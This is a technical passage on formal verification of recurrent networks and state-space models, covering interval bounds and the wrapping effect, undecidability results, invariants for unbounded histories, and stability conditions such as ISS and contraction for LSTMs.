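The bound is 0.5ε after one step, 13ε after ten, 93ε after twenty and about 3,700ε after forty, while the true states never get more than 4.7ε from the origin. The bound grows because every step encloses a rotated set in a new box, and the empty corners of that box become part of the next step's starting set. This is called the wrapping effect. Using a disk avoids the problem here because a disk is still a disk after a rotation, and Xie and Alanwar's disk for this network never has a radius greater than 4.7ε.

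The same thing happens in trained networks. Xie and Alanwar trained two state-space models with rotating states to classify film reviews of up to 512 words. They compared the computed effect of a tiny change to the input with an estimate of its true effect. With intervals, the computed effect was typically about $5 \times 10^{65}$ times too large. With disks, it was between 5,200 and 6,200 times too large. This is still very loose, but it did not get worse when they added thousands of words before the review.

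For LSTMs and GRUs, the largest change to a single word that the interval method could certify fell with the word's distance from the end of the review. At 16 steps from the end, it was less than a thousandth of the change certified for the last word, and at 128 steps it was zero. Small differences between hidden states typically shrank along the same reviews, so the networks themselves did not cause this drop. At 64 steps from the end, CROWN, a linear relaxation method, still certified at least a tenth of the change it could certify for the last word, on every review tested. But each bound took 160 to 181 seconds, for networks with two layers of width 64.

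Intervals do not wrap in the running example because it carries only one number, whose weight, 0.9, is positive. Mamba's state has many numbers, but each is updated separately and multiplied by a coefficient that is never negative, so its recurrence does not cause wrapping either. In Xie and Alanwar's Mamba models, the certified change was 10 to 18 times larger for a word 1,024 steps back than for the last one. One would expect this of a network that forgets, and they base their certificates for contexts of any length on it.

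Prover and POPQORN showed the opposite pattern on digits, certifying smaller changes to early slices than to late ones. Ryou and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, which accumulate over more steps when the change comes early. A small certified change to an early input may therefore be due more to the verifier's imprecision than to the network's sensitivity to that input.

### Robustness around one sequence, safety over all of them

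Nearly all of these certified shares address a narrower question than Zakrzewski's. Pal and colleagues distinguish local properties, which concern a specific input or set of inputs, from global ones, which must hold over the whole input space. The usual local property is robustness, which means that small changes to a given recorded sequence do not alter the network's answer. POPQORN, Prover and ZeroSplitVerifier all test robustness, as do the main experiments of Jacoby and colleagues, which allow changes of up to 0.01 around 25 fixed inputs, each repeated at every time step. A fuel gauge needs a global guarantee that the output is acceptable for every sequence the sensors could produce.

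Proving robustness around many sequences does not provide such a guarantee. In the running example, a certificate that allows each input to change by 0.01 covers a hundredth of the range at each step. Covering every admissible history of $T$ steps would take $100^T$ certificates, or a million for three steps and $10^{40}$ for twenty. Each certificate covers a small box rather than a single point, but the number needed still grows exponentially with $T$, as it does for the grid.

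Running a verifier once on the full input range avoids this, but the bounds loosen as the range widens. On one of the digit networks, a two-layer LSTM, Prover with fixed planes certified 73% of images when pixels could change by 0.01, but only 39% at 0.013. Adjustable planes raised these figures to 92% and 89%, but pixel changes of this size are still tiny compared with a pixel's full range.

A few global results exist for small systems. Jacoby and colleagues analyze a one-unit ReLU network that adds up its inputs and resets to zero whenever the total is negative. For every sequence of five inputs between −3 and 3, the output stays at or below 15, and interval propagation gives exactly that limit. The pendulum and cart studies also cover a whole set of starting states, but in both, the system generates its own inputs, so the starting state determines the entire history. The pendulum's histories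 therefore vary in only two dimensions and the carts' in four, however many steps they last. A sensor signal, by contrast, can change independently at every step.

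## Proofs that hold for histories of any length

A network in service keeps running after the last step checked, so a proof for a fixed length does not address Zakrzewski's first premise, that the output depends on an unlimited history of inputs. But past inputs affect the network's later behavior only through the hidden state, so a proof about hidden states covers histories of every length. How much easier this makes verification depends on how much information a hidden state can hold.

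### How much a hidden state can hold

In exact arithmetic, one number can hold an entire history. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, use the recurrence

$$h_t = \tfrac{1}{4}\,h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad h_0 = 0,$$

where every input is 0 or 1. The inputs 1, 1, 0 produce the states 1, 1.25 and 0.3125. In base 4 the last of these is 0.11, and its digits are the inputs in reverse order. Each new input pushes the older ones a digit further to the right, where they matter less to the size of the number, but none of them disappears. The state has a fixed size, yet no two histories of the same length lead to the same state.

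A network that stores this much can behave like a general-purpose computer. The standard mathematical model of a computer, the Turing machine, reads and writes symbols on a tape of unlimited length. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will ever stop, so the problem is called undecidable. If a network's hidden state holds the tape, then deciding whether the state ever enters a certain region is equivalent to deciding whether the machine ever stops, and is therefore undecidable too.

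Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that four numbers are enough for this. Their ReLU network has at most four units in each layer. It receives a starting state and then runs repeatedly on its own output, with no further inputs. One number stores the tape to the left of the machine's current position, and another stores the tape to the right together with the machine's internal state. The other two hold intermediate results and a warning flag.

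The flag is the new part of the construction. A verifier's question covers a box of starting states, almost none of which represent a valid tape. If the simulation reads an invalid digit, the flag rises above zero and stays there, so these states cannot produce a false answer.

The question is whether any starting state in one box ever leads to a state in another. Its difficulty depends on the limit on the number of steps:

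- If the limit is written out in full, with one mark per step, the problem is NP-complete, like the exact verification of feedforward networks.
- If the limit is an ordinary binary number, thirty digits can stand for a billion steps. The problem is then NEXP-complete, which provably rules out any algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question.
- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable.

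The hidden state has four numbers in all three cases, so a small hidden state alone does not make the check easy. But the proof relies on exact arithmetic, and the last two cases also rely on ReLU units. For tanh, Bournez and colleagues prove only that a version with a tolerance and a written-out limit is NP-complete.

### What the undecidability results assume

The same boundary between limited and unlimited time appears when a network controls something. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) study one or more controllers with memory, each acting on an environment it may observe only in part. They state properties in linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". If the property concerns a fixed number of steps, and the network and environment consist of linear pieces, a mixed-integer linear program always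 gives an answer. For properties with no time limit, the problem is undecidable. The proof, in the paper's longer version, uses older results that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines, so it too requires states of unlimited precision.

Dantsin and Wolpert (2024) prove a much broader claim in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*. They adapt Rice's theorem, a classic result about computer programs, to show that every nontrivial extensional property of recurrent networks is undecidable. A property is extensional if it depends only on the function a network computes, as robustness to small input changes does. Running time is not extensional because it depends on how the network computes the function. A property is nontrivial if some networks have it and others lack it.

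This result depends on an unusually generous definition of a recurrent network, so it rules out less of what an engineer might want to prove than it first appears to. The machine it defines has unlimited storage for exact fractions. It can add vectors, multiply them by matrices and apply ReLU, but it also has instructions for counting, jumping to another instruction and stopping, and it may run forever. The counting and jumping instructions are enough to run any computer program, and the proof uses these rather than the neural operations. A network that applies one fixed update at each step, like the running example, has no such instructions, so the result for four-unit networks seems the more relevant warning.

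All these results rule out a method that answers correctly for every network in a class, but they do not rule out a proof about a particular network. Dantsin and Wolpert compare this to software, where engineers verify programs despite Rice's theorem.

### Finite precision

Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, which changes the theory more than the practice. Alsmann and Lange study whether some input sequence leads a state-space model to a chosen output, which can represent a failure. This problem is undecidable in exact arithmetic. In their proof, the input sequence lists the steps of a simple machine with two counters, and a three-layer model tracks the counts and rejects the sequence if any step is invalid. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length, because that many bits can store the counts.

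If the number of bits is fixed, there are only finitely many hidden states. A long enough sequence must then bring the model back to a state it has already been in, and cutting out the inputs in between gives a shorter sequence with the same ending. It follows that if any sequence causes a failure, then one of at most

$$2^{2Ldb}$$

inputs does, where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the number of values per layer and $b$ the number of bits per value. An algorithm can search up to this length and stop, so the problem is decidable.

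However, even for two layers of 64 values with 16 bits each, the limit is $2^{4096}$, or about $10^{1233}$ inputs. A cleverer search is unlikely to help in the worst case. Alsmann and Lange show that the problem is PSPACE-complete for models whose coefficients depend on the input, as Mamba's do, even with only six bits per value. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, and every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case.

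Listing the states is practical only for very small networks. A 16-bit version of the running example has at most 65,536 states and as many inputs, and a computer could check all 4.3 billion combinations. A network with ten 16-bit numbers in its hidden state would have about $10^{48}$ states. A proof for a larger network therefore has to cover many states at once.

### An invariant for the running example

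An invariant is a set of hidden states that contains the starting state and that no admissible input can make the network leave. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, 2020) adds the condition, for a safety proof, that the set contains no state that violates the property. If a set meets all these conditions, the property holds for histories of any length, because the network starts inside the set and each step keeps it there.

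In the running example, consider the interval from $-c$ to $c$. For any state in the interval and any admissible input, the sum inside the tanh is at most $0.9c + 0.5$ in size. The next state therefore stays inside the interval as long as

$$\tanh(0.9c + 0.5) \le c.$$

The smallest $c$ that satisfies this makes the two sides equal and is about 0.853. The starting state of 0 lies inside the interval, so the state stays within about ±0.853 for histories of any length. No smaller interval would work, because with an input of 1 at every step, the output reaches 0.851 at the fifth step and then approaches $c$ without reaching it. The property "the output never exceeds 0.86" therefore holds for histories of any length, while "the output never exceeds 0.85" fails at the fifth step.

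An engineer can find an invariant without solving the equation, by guessing an interval and checking it with one calculation. A guess of ±0.9 works, since tanh(0.9 · 0.9 + 0.5) is 0.864, which is below 0.9. A guess of ±0.8 fails, because the next state could be 0.840. Choosing an interval with a little slack also makes the proof hold on a real computer, where arithmetic is rounded. From within ±0.86, the next state is at most 0.855, and this margin of 0.005 is far larger than the rounding errors of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

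An invariant can also prove properties that compare one step with the next. The bounds in the previous section showed that the output changes by at most 0.6 between the first step and the second. To extend this to every pair of neighbouring steps, it is enough to bound

$$\tanh(0.9h + 0.5x) - h$$

for $h$ between −0.853 and 0.853 and $x$ between −1 and 1. The maximum is about 0.592, at $h = -0.853$ and $x = 1$, and by symmetry a fall can't be larger. The output therefore never changes by more than 0.6 in one step, however long the network has been running. The whole history has been replaced by one unknown state and one unknown input.

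Some networks need a different invariant for each kind of input. Zhang and colleagues study networks that model how people judge which way a cloud of dots is drifting. Each run has 110 steps, divided into phases for waiting, watching and responding. Each phase lasts many steps, so the tool can look for a region that the network's state does not leave during that phase. In the running example, the interval from 0 to 0.853 is an invariant as long as no input is negative, but a single negative input can take the state out of it.

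### Guessing and checking a bound

Invariants are easy to check but hard to find, especially when a hidden state has many numbers that affect one another. Finding them automatically is undecidable in general, so tools search only for invariants of a simple form.

Jacoby and colleagues guess that each number in the hidden state grows by at most a fixed amount per step. They then use an ordinary feedforward verifier to check the guess and to prove the property. Their example is the one-unit accumulator from the previous section:

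$$v_t = \max(0,\ v_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad -3 \le x_t \le 3.$$

The property to verify is that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The method cuts the recurrent connection once instead of copying the network five times. The stored value becomes an ordinary input $m$, and the time step becomes another input $t$. The guess is that the stored value at step $t$ is at most $3(t-1)$.

The verifier first has to confirm the guess that the stored value $m$ is at most $3(t-1)$ at every step $t$. This holds at step 1, where $m$ is 0. If it holds at step $t$, the new value is at most $3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$, which is the limit for step $t+1$. The verifier then finds that the output is at most 12 + 3 = 15 for any $t$ from 1 to 5, any $m$ within the limit and any admissible input, which proves the property.

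The tool can find the growth rate of 3 with a binary search. Suppose it starts with a range from −8 to 8 and tries the midpoint, 0. The check fails because the stored value can grow, so the tool tries 4. This limit is valid, but it is too weak to prove the property because it allows an output of 19. The tool then tries 2, which is too low, and then 3, which succeeds.

The search is harder when the units affect one another. In another of their examples, one unit adds the stored value of a second unit to its own. If the second unit stays at zero, a growth rate of 8 is a valid limit for the first. But the second unit can become positive, and when its limit is raised to allow for this, the limit on the first is no longer valid. For such layers, Jacoby and colleagues use a mixed-integer program to choose all the rates together.

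The network that the verifier checks gains only the time input, however many steps there are. This is why the method took 2.5 seconds on the 180-step problem that unrolling had not solved in 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues ran 2,850 robustness checks, over 2 to 20 steps, on six larger speaker-recognition networks with roughly 220 units each. The median check took 5.4 seconds and the longest about an hour and a half. The tool proved 1,919 of the properties (67%) and left the rest undecided.

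These proofs still have a fixed horizon, because a limit that grows with time eventually becomes too weak. This is unavoidable for the accumulator, because six inputs of 3 take the output to 18. But this kind of limit also becomes too weak for a network whose state stays bounded. In the running example, the state can reach 0.462 after one step, so the growth rate must be at least 0.462. After three steps the limit is 1.39, which is useless because tanh never exceeds 1. Jacoby and colleagues likewise proved fewer properties over longer sequences, and they attribute this to limits that keep growing while the actual values usually do not.

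### Three ways to settle unlimited properties

*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) presents the first algorithm that can prove that a system controlled by a recurrent network stays in a safe region forever. The algorithm computes a set containing every action the controller could take while the system is in that region, then checks that no action in the set can lead out of it. This in effect tests whether the safe region is itself an invariant.

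With Paoletti, they later extended this to three procedures. The first examines every run up to a fixed number of steps. The second, lasso search, looks for a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached its goal. Such a run can repeat the loop forever, so it disproves a claim that the goal is always reached eventually. Both the environment and the controller's hidden state have to return exactly, so the search needs exact sets of states, because two overestimated sets can overlap even if no real run forms a loop. The third procedure looks for an invariant.

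The table shows which claims each procedure can settle. A "yes" means the procedure succeeds in some cases, since no procedure can succeed in all of them.

| Procedure | Prove "always" | Disprove "always" | Prove "eventually" | Disprove "eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of steps | no | yes | yes | no |
| Lasso search | no | no | no | yes |
| Invariant | yes | no | no | yes |

Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants from two directions. One search starts with the initial states and adds whatever the system can reach in one step, two steps and so on, until a step adds nothing new. The other starts with every conceivable state and applies the update again and again, until all the states that remain satisfy the property. (The first few steps then need their own check.)

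The running example shows why both searches are useful, although its tanh would first need to be approximated by linear pieces. The search that starts from 0 never ends, because the reachable interval grows a little at every step. When the search starts from ±1 instead, the interval shrinks to ±0.885 and then to ±0.861, which proves after two steps that the output never exceeds 0.87.

An invariant can also be far simpler than the bounds suggest. In one small network that Hosseini and colleagues analyze, the incoming signal is never positive, so the output stays at zero forever, and zero alone is an invariant. Interval propagation nevertheless gives upper bounds on the output of 1, 2 and 3 after one, two and three steps.

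They tested the method on a standard control problem, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The property to prove is that the pole's angle always stays within a limit and the cart always stays near the centre. For a controller with two layers of 16 recurrent units, the tool proved this for all four angle limits, in 5 to 12 seconds each. A controller with one layer of 16 units failed under every limit, and each check took less than three seconds.

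A controller with one layer of 32 units was harder. The tool proved the property for the narrowest limit in 41 seconds but timed out after 10,000 seconds on two of the three wider ones. The proof for the narrowest limit implies the property for both of these, so the difficulty lay in the search, not the controller. The results apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart and pole. The controller's inputs come from that system, and a sensor signal that can change freely at every step would be a harder test.

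### Contexts of any length in state-space models

State-space models offer a more direct route to invariants, because the update is linear in the state. Suppose that one number in the state follows

$$h_t = a_t\,h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad 0 \le a_t \le a_{\max} < 1, \qquad |u_t| \le U.$$

Then the interval

$$|h| \le \frac{U}{1 - a_{\max}}$$

is an invariant, since $a_{\max}$ times this limit plus $U$ gives the same limit again. If we remove the tanh from the running example, it becomes an update of this kind with $a_{\max} = 0.9$ and $U = 0.5$, and its state never leaves ±5. In Mamba, each number in the state has its own separate update with a coefficient between 0 and 1, so an engineer can calculate such intervals one by one. The intervals for one layer then limit the inputs to the next.

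Xie and Alanwar used this idea to certify text classifiers. The input is a review preceded by a long context, such as a passage of licence text repeated many times, and an attacker may alter each copy differently. They calculate how one pass through the passage changes the interval for each number in the state, then solve for intervals that another pass leaves unchanged. The amount of computation depends on the length of the passage but not on the number of copies.

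One version of the certificate covers only the limit of infinitely many copies. For ordinarily trained models, it guaranteed the classification of 84% to 93.5% of reviews when every number representing a word could change by up to $10^{-8}$. It does not cover any finite context, because the state approaches its limit without reaching it. Another version covers every number of copies, from none to infinitely many. Its intervals must contain the initial state, the limit and everything in between, and it certified at most 0.5% of reviews for any of these models.

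Including the stronger certificate in the training objective helped a great deal. Xie and Alanwar tested this on models based on minGRU, a simplified GRU whose gates depend only on the input, and allowed an attacker to replace words with near-synonyms. The models classified 83.7% of unaltered reviews correctly. For 72.2% of reviews, they had certificates that held for any number of copies, only 2.8 percentage points fewer than for reviews with no context.

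Mamba kept 99% of its certificates under the same training, but its accuracy fell below 78% in two of three training runs. All of these models also had a cap on how long they could retain information. After 4,096 neutral words, their states held no detectable trace of the review. That may not matter for a film-review classifier, but it would matter for a model that must retain information for that long.

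These guarantees cover one repeated passage at a time, so they fall far short of Zakrzewski's requirement that a network behave correctly for every history. A further certificate comes closer because it covers every context made from a given set of words, in any order and of any length. With a set of one neutral word, the method certified that no such context could change the prediction for 85.5% of reviews with Mamba and 75.7% with the minGRU models. With sets of 8 or 64 words, it certified no reviews. The models were small, with two layers of width 64, and the certificates apply to exact arithmetic rather than the 32-bit arithmetic of a deployed model.

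#### Slow changes that short training inputs miss

Training on short inputs can make a model appear safer than it is over long ones. In Mamba and minGRU, everything that a number in the state receives is scaled by roughly $1 - a$, where $a$ is the share of the old value that it keeps. In simplified form,

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + (1-a)\,v_t, \qquad |v_t| \le 1.$$

Whatever $a$ is, the state can eventually approach ±1, but it moves more slowly when $a$ is larger. With $a = 0.9999$, it can cover only 5% of the distance in 512 steps, the maximum length of the training reviews. In 50,000 steps, it can cover more than 99%.

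If training penalizes wide bounds at the end of each review, the model can reduce the penalty by updating some numbers in its state more slowly, without changing their eventual range. Xie and Alanwar prove that no penalty calculated over a fixed number of steps avoids this problem unless training also limits how slow the updates can become. In their first experiments, Mamba and minGRU models lost their certificates for infinite contexts, mostly because of updates too slow to show up within 512 words. The remedy is to calculate the penalty from the eventual range, or from the certificate that covers every number of copies.

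The training schedule caused part of Mamba's loss of certificates for infinite contexts. A gentler schedule preserved 78.5% of the certificates without any other change.

#### Why intervals fail for some LSTMs

The same approach can fail for an LSTM, even when the influence of its past fades. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two hidden units in which any two states converge when given the same inputs. If the inputs are at most ε in size, the states it can reach all lie within a distance of one another proportional to ε. Yet for every ε above zero, the interval bound eventually grows to a width of at least 0.94, nearly half the range from −1 to 1.

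The weights between the two units have mixed signs, so their effects partly cancel in the real network but add up in the interval bound. A smaller input range only delays the bound's growth. Shrinking ε can make the bound as narrow as one likes at any fixed step, so a check over a fixed length might not reveal the problem.

The resulting interval is a valid invariant but too wide to be useful. A better-shaped set exists for this LSTM, since its actual states stay close together. Xie and Alanwar leave open whether any description of fixed size can give useful bounds for gated networks in general over unlimited time.

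## When a recurrent network forgets its past

The LSTM at the end of the previous section had a wide interval bound, although its actual states converged whenever it received the same inputs. Zakrzewski's third premise relies on this kind of convergence. If two runs of a network reach the same state after receiving the same recent inputs, whatever came earlier no longer matters. Zakrzewski assumes that stable networks behave this way, but engineers use "stable" for several properties, and only some of them make a network forget.

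### Bounded states are not enough

The weakest of these properties is that the hidden state stays within fixed limits. Every tanh network has it, including this variant of the running example:

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad -1 \le x_t \le 1, \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

Suppose the first input is 1 and all later inputs are 0. The state goes from 0.762 to 0.909 and 0.949, then settles at about 0.957. If the first input is −1, it settles at about −0.957. This network is a latch that keeps the sign of the first input as long as the later inputs are zero. In the running example, the same two histories lead to states that are 0.924 apart after the first step, and each further step reduces the difference by at least 10%. After 50 more steps, it is below 0.005.

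The two networks behave differently because they put different weights on the old state. The slope of tanh is never above 1, so a weight of 0.9 always brings two states closer together. A weight of 2 nearly doubles the distance between two states close to zero, and the growth stops only where tanh flattens out. However, the latch keeps only the sign of the first input, so a first input of 0.5 also leads to 0.957.

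Later inputs can overwrite the stored sign. Starting from 0.957, it takes three consecutive inputs of −1 to flip it. Once the latch has settled, the sign can never change if every later input is at most 0.53 in size. If the input is 1 at every step, every run converges to the same resting state. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020) show in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* that, more generally, weak inputs can leave a network with several stable responses to the same input sequence, while strong enough inputs force a single response. A network that appears to forget its past in tests with strong inputs can therefore still retain an old error when inputs are weak.

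### Which kinds of stability imply forgetting

Control engineers often ask for input-to-state stability, or ISS. A network has this property if

$$\lVert h_t\rVert \;\le\; \beta(\lVert h_0\rVert,\,t) \;+\; \gamma\bigl(\max_s \lVert x_s\rVert\bigr),$$

where β shrinks to zero as time passes, and γ is zero for zero inputs and grows with their size. (Networks with constant terms get an extra term for these.) In words, the state eventually stays within a distance of zero that depends only on how large the inputs are. The latch fails this test, since its state stays at 0.957 when the inputs are zero.

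Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, write that ISS makes the effect of the starting state vanish. That is true of the first term in the bound, but the states themselves need not converge. Consider a unit with a gate:

$$h_t = \tfrac12\tanh(h_{t-1}) + \sigma(10h_{t-1} + 10x_t - 10)\,\tanh(2x_t).$$

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The first part at least halves the old state, and the second is never larger than $\tanh(2|x_t|)$. It follows that

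$$|h_t| \;\le\; \frac{|h_0|}{2^t} + 2\tanh\bigl(2\max_s|x_s|\bigr),$$

so the unit is input-to-state stable. Now start it at zero and compare two histories. In one, the first input is 1 and all later inputs are 0.5, and the state settles at 1.173. In the other, the first input is 0 and the later inputs are again 0.5, and the state settles at 0.011. The first input leaves a permanent mark as long as the later ones stay at 0.5. ISS only guarantees that a long run of zeros will remove it.

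Incremental input-to-state stability compares two runs instead of comparing one run with zero:

$$\lVert h_t - h'_t\rVert \;\le\; \beta(\lVert h_0 - h'_0\rVert,\,t) \;+\; \gamma\bigl(\max_s \lVert x_s - x'_s\rVert\bigr).$$

This does imply forgetting. If two histories agree from some step onwards, we can treat the two states at that step as the starting states. The second term is then zero, and the first shrinks to zero. Incremental stability also implies ISS if a network at zero stays there when its inputs are zero, because every run can then be compared with the run that stays at zero.

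Contraction is stronger still. It means that for some fixed λ below 1,

$$\lVert f(h,x) - f(h',x)\rVert \;\le\; \lambda\,\lVert h - h'\rVert$$

for every input and every pair of states. The running example satisfies this with λ = 0.9. Contraction also provides robustness bounds that don't depend on the length of the history. In the running example, if two histories differ by at most 0.01 at every step, the outputs never differ by more than

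$$\frac{0.5 \cdot 0.01}{1 - 0.9} = 0.05.$$

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) points out that if small differences instead grow from step to step, no bound of this kind holds for all input lengths.

A network can forget without contracting. If the latch's weight is 1 instead of 2, two states that receive the same inputs still converge, but the gap between them isn't guaranteed to shrink by a fixed factor at each step, because convergence slows as both states approach zero. After a first input of 1 followed by zeros, the state is still 0.12 after 100 steps and 0.012 after 10,000. The table compares the four networks.

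| Network | Bounded | ISS | Incremental ISS | Contraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, weight 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| tanh unit, weight 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gated unit | yes | yes | no | no |
| Latch, weight 2 | yes | no | no | no |

#### Fading memory and echo states

The four properties in the table concern hidden states, while fading memory concerns the influence of an input on the output, which shrinks to zero as the input recedes into the past. Hanson (2020), in *Universal Approximation of Input-Output Maps and Dynamical Systems by Neural Network Architectures*, notes that a stable model becomes unstable if one adds hidden variables that grow without bound but never affect the output. Failing a stability test therefore doesn't prove that old inputs still affect the output. Hanson also proves that if a model is incrementally stable, a finite number of recent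 inputs determines its output to within any chosen tolerance.

A network has the related echo state property if exactly one sequence of states is consistent with each infinite input history. The latch lacks this property because an input history of zeros is consistent with a state fixed at 0, at 0.957 or at −0.957.

Researchers have long used such terms interchangeably. *Echoes of the Past* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2025) works out how they relate. If the hidden states lie in a closed, bounded set, as we can assume for a tanh network, then the echo state property implies fading memory. If the inputs also lie in a closed, bounded set, it implies that all pairs of runs converge by a common deadline.

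Without the echo state property, there may be no fixed number of steps that makes every starting state irrelevant, even if every pair of runs converges. In Ortega and Rossmannek's counterexample, the state moves around a circle. Positions run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the same point as 0, and each step squares the position. Every run converges to 0, so any two runs converge to each other. But a run that starts at 0.999999 is near the far side of the circle after 19 steps, and one that starts at 0.999999999999 is there after 39. Starting closer to 1 delays the trip around the circle, and the delay has no upper limit.

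### Certifying stability from the weights

For a simple recurrent network, $h_t = \tanh(Wh_{t-1} + Ux_t)$, contraction is easy to certify. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, use the condition $\lVert W\rVert < 1$, where the norm is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The test is sufficient but not necessary. Take two units that each keep half of their own state, with the second also feeding the first with a weight of 2:

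$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The norm is about 2.1, so the test fails. Yet the second unit forgets on its own, and the first then forgets too. If we multiply the difference in the second unit by five and define distance as the larger of the two units' differences, the network contracts by a factor of 0.9 per step. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) likewise extends the basic contraction test to weighted distances.

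#### Two inequalities for an LSTM

An LSTM carries two vectors, which together make up its hidden state. One is a store $c$, and the other is the latest output $h$:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\tanh(c_t).$$

The products are entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the store is kept, the input gate $i_t$ how much of the new candidate value $g_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ how much is output. The gates and the candidate depend on the current input and the previous output.

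Bonassi and colleagues first bound each gate. For the forget gate, with inputs between −1 and 1, the bound is

$$\bar f = \sigma\bigl(\lVert [\,W_f\;\;U_f\;\;b_f\,]\rVert_\infty\bigr),$$

where $W_f$, $U_f$ and $b_f$ are the gate's input weights, recurrent weights and constants, and the norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The bounds $\bar\imath$ and $\bar o$ for the other two gates have the same form. The LSTM is then input-to-state stable if

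$$(1+\bar o)\,\bar f < 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1+\bar o)\,\bar\imath\,\lVert U_c\rVert_1 < 1,$$

where $U_c$ holds the weights from the previous output to the candidate, and its norm is the largest column sum of absolute values.

The proof sums the absolute values of all the entries of $c$ and $h$. Since the new output is at most $\bar o$ times the new store in size, the total is at most $1+\bar o$ times the size of the new store. The size of the new store is at most $\bar f$ times that of the old store plus $\bar\imath\lVert U_c\rVert_1$ times that of the old output, plus terms from the input and the constants. Under the two inequalities, the contributions from the old store and the old output both shrink.

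This has a consequence for memory. The sigmoid of a number that is never negative is at least 0.5, so $\bar o$ is at least 0.5, and the first inequality then requires

$$\bar f < \frac{1}{1.5} = \frac23.$$

The forget gate therefore removes more than a third of the store at every step, so less than 2% remains after ten steps. The gate would have to stay at about 0.993 to keep half of a value for 100 steps, so the condition rules out the way LSTMs normally hold information for a long time.

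Strictly speaking, it does not rule out all long memory, because part of the store can return through the output and the candidate. Suppose a one-unit LSTM has a forget gate fixed at 0.66, the other two gates fixed at 0.5, and a weight of 1.33 from the output to the candidate. It narrowly satisfies both inequalities. But with zero inputs, a small stored value keeps about

$$0.66 + 0.5 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 1.33 \approx 0.99$$

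of itself at each step.

Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, extended this work and found a condition that measures the total directly:

$$\bar f + \bar o\,\bar\imath\,\lVert U_c\rVert < 1.$$

It adds the share that the forget gate keeps to the share that can return through the output. The forget gate can take any value below 1 if the feedback through the output is weak enough, so the limit of 2/3 came from the earlier proof rather than from ISS itself.

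#### The incremental condition

Forgetting needs the incremental property, for which Terzi and colleagues give a separate test. It follows two runs with the same inputs and bounds the differences $\Delta c$ and $\Delta h$ between them:

$$\Delta c_t \le \bar f\,\Delta c_{t-1} + \alpha\,\Delta h_{t-1}, \qquad \Delta h_t \le \bar o\,\Delta c_t + \tfrac14\tanh(S)\,\lVert U_o\rVert\,\Delta h_{t-1}.$$

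If $\bar g$ is the largest possible candidate value, then $S = \bar\imath\,\bar g/(1-\bar f)$ is the largest value the store can hold, and

$$\alpha = \tfrac14\lVert U_f\rVert\,S + \bar\imath\,\lVert U_c\rVert + \tfrac14\lVert U_i\rVert\,\bar g.$$

A difference in the output can reach the store through the forget gate, the candidate or the input gate, and the three terms cover these three routes. The factor ¼ is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. The LSTM is incrementally stable if applying the two bounds repeatedly shrinks every difference to zero. An engineer can check this from the eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix, however many units the network has.

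Because of the first term in α, a longer memory requires a forget gate that responds much less to the network's previous output. As $\bar f$ approaches 1, the store can hold larger values, so a slight difference in the forget gate has a larger effect. If the other two gates are fixed at 0.5, the candidate never exceeds 0.9, and only the forget gate depends on the previous output, then with $\bar f = 0.9$ the norm of the forget gate's recurrent weights $U_f$ has to be below about 0.18. With $\bar f = 0.99$, the memory is ten times longer and the norm has to be below 0.0018, a hundred times smaller.

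*Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the test. The original bounds on the gates allow each entry of the output to be as large as 1, but a gate and a bounded store keep the output below that. Using the smaller output range tightens the bounds on the gates, which then tightens the bounds on the store and the output. This is the same idea as the shrinking interval that proved a limit for the running example. On 20 LSTMs with random weights, 20 rounds of tightening reduced the matrix's largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) by 32% on average. All 20 networks then passed, which they had not done under the original test.

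Yoshihara and colleagues also use the weights to calculate an upper limit on the recovery time, the number of steps after a disturbance until the output is back within a chosen distance of what it would otherwise have been. Incremental stability by itself implies only that the network recovers eventually.

#### Networks that are stable by design

Some architectures need no test of this kind for ISS. In a chaos-free network, the candidate depends only on the input, and the old state passes through tanh and then a forget gate. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) prove in *Chaos-Free Networks Are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks* that every such network is input-to-state stable, whatever its weights. But this stability does not guarantee that the network forgets. The gated unit above is a chaos-free network with one unit, and it remembered its first input.

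For incremental stability, De Carli and colleagues give a sufficient condition for each layer:

$$\bar f + \tfrac14\lVert R_f\rVert + \tfrac14\lVert R_i\rVert\,\bar g < 1,$$

where $R_f$ and $R_i$ are the weights from the old state to the forget and input gates. For the gated unit, the left-hand side is about 3. All the chaos-free networks they trained without a stability penalty also violated the condition. That doesn't prove that these networks fail to forget, because the condition is only sufficient.

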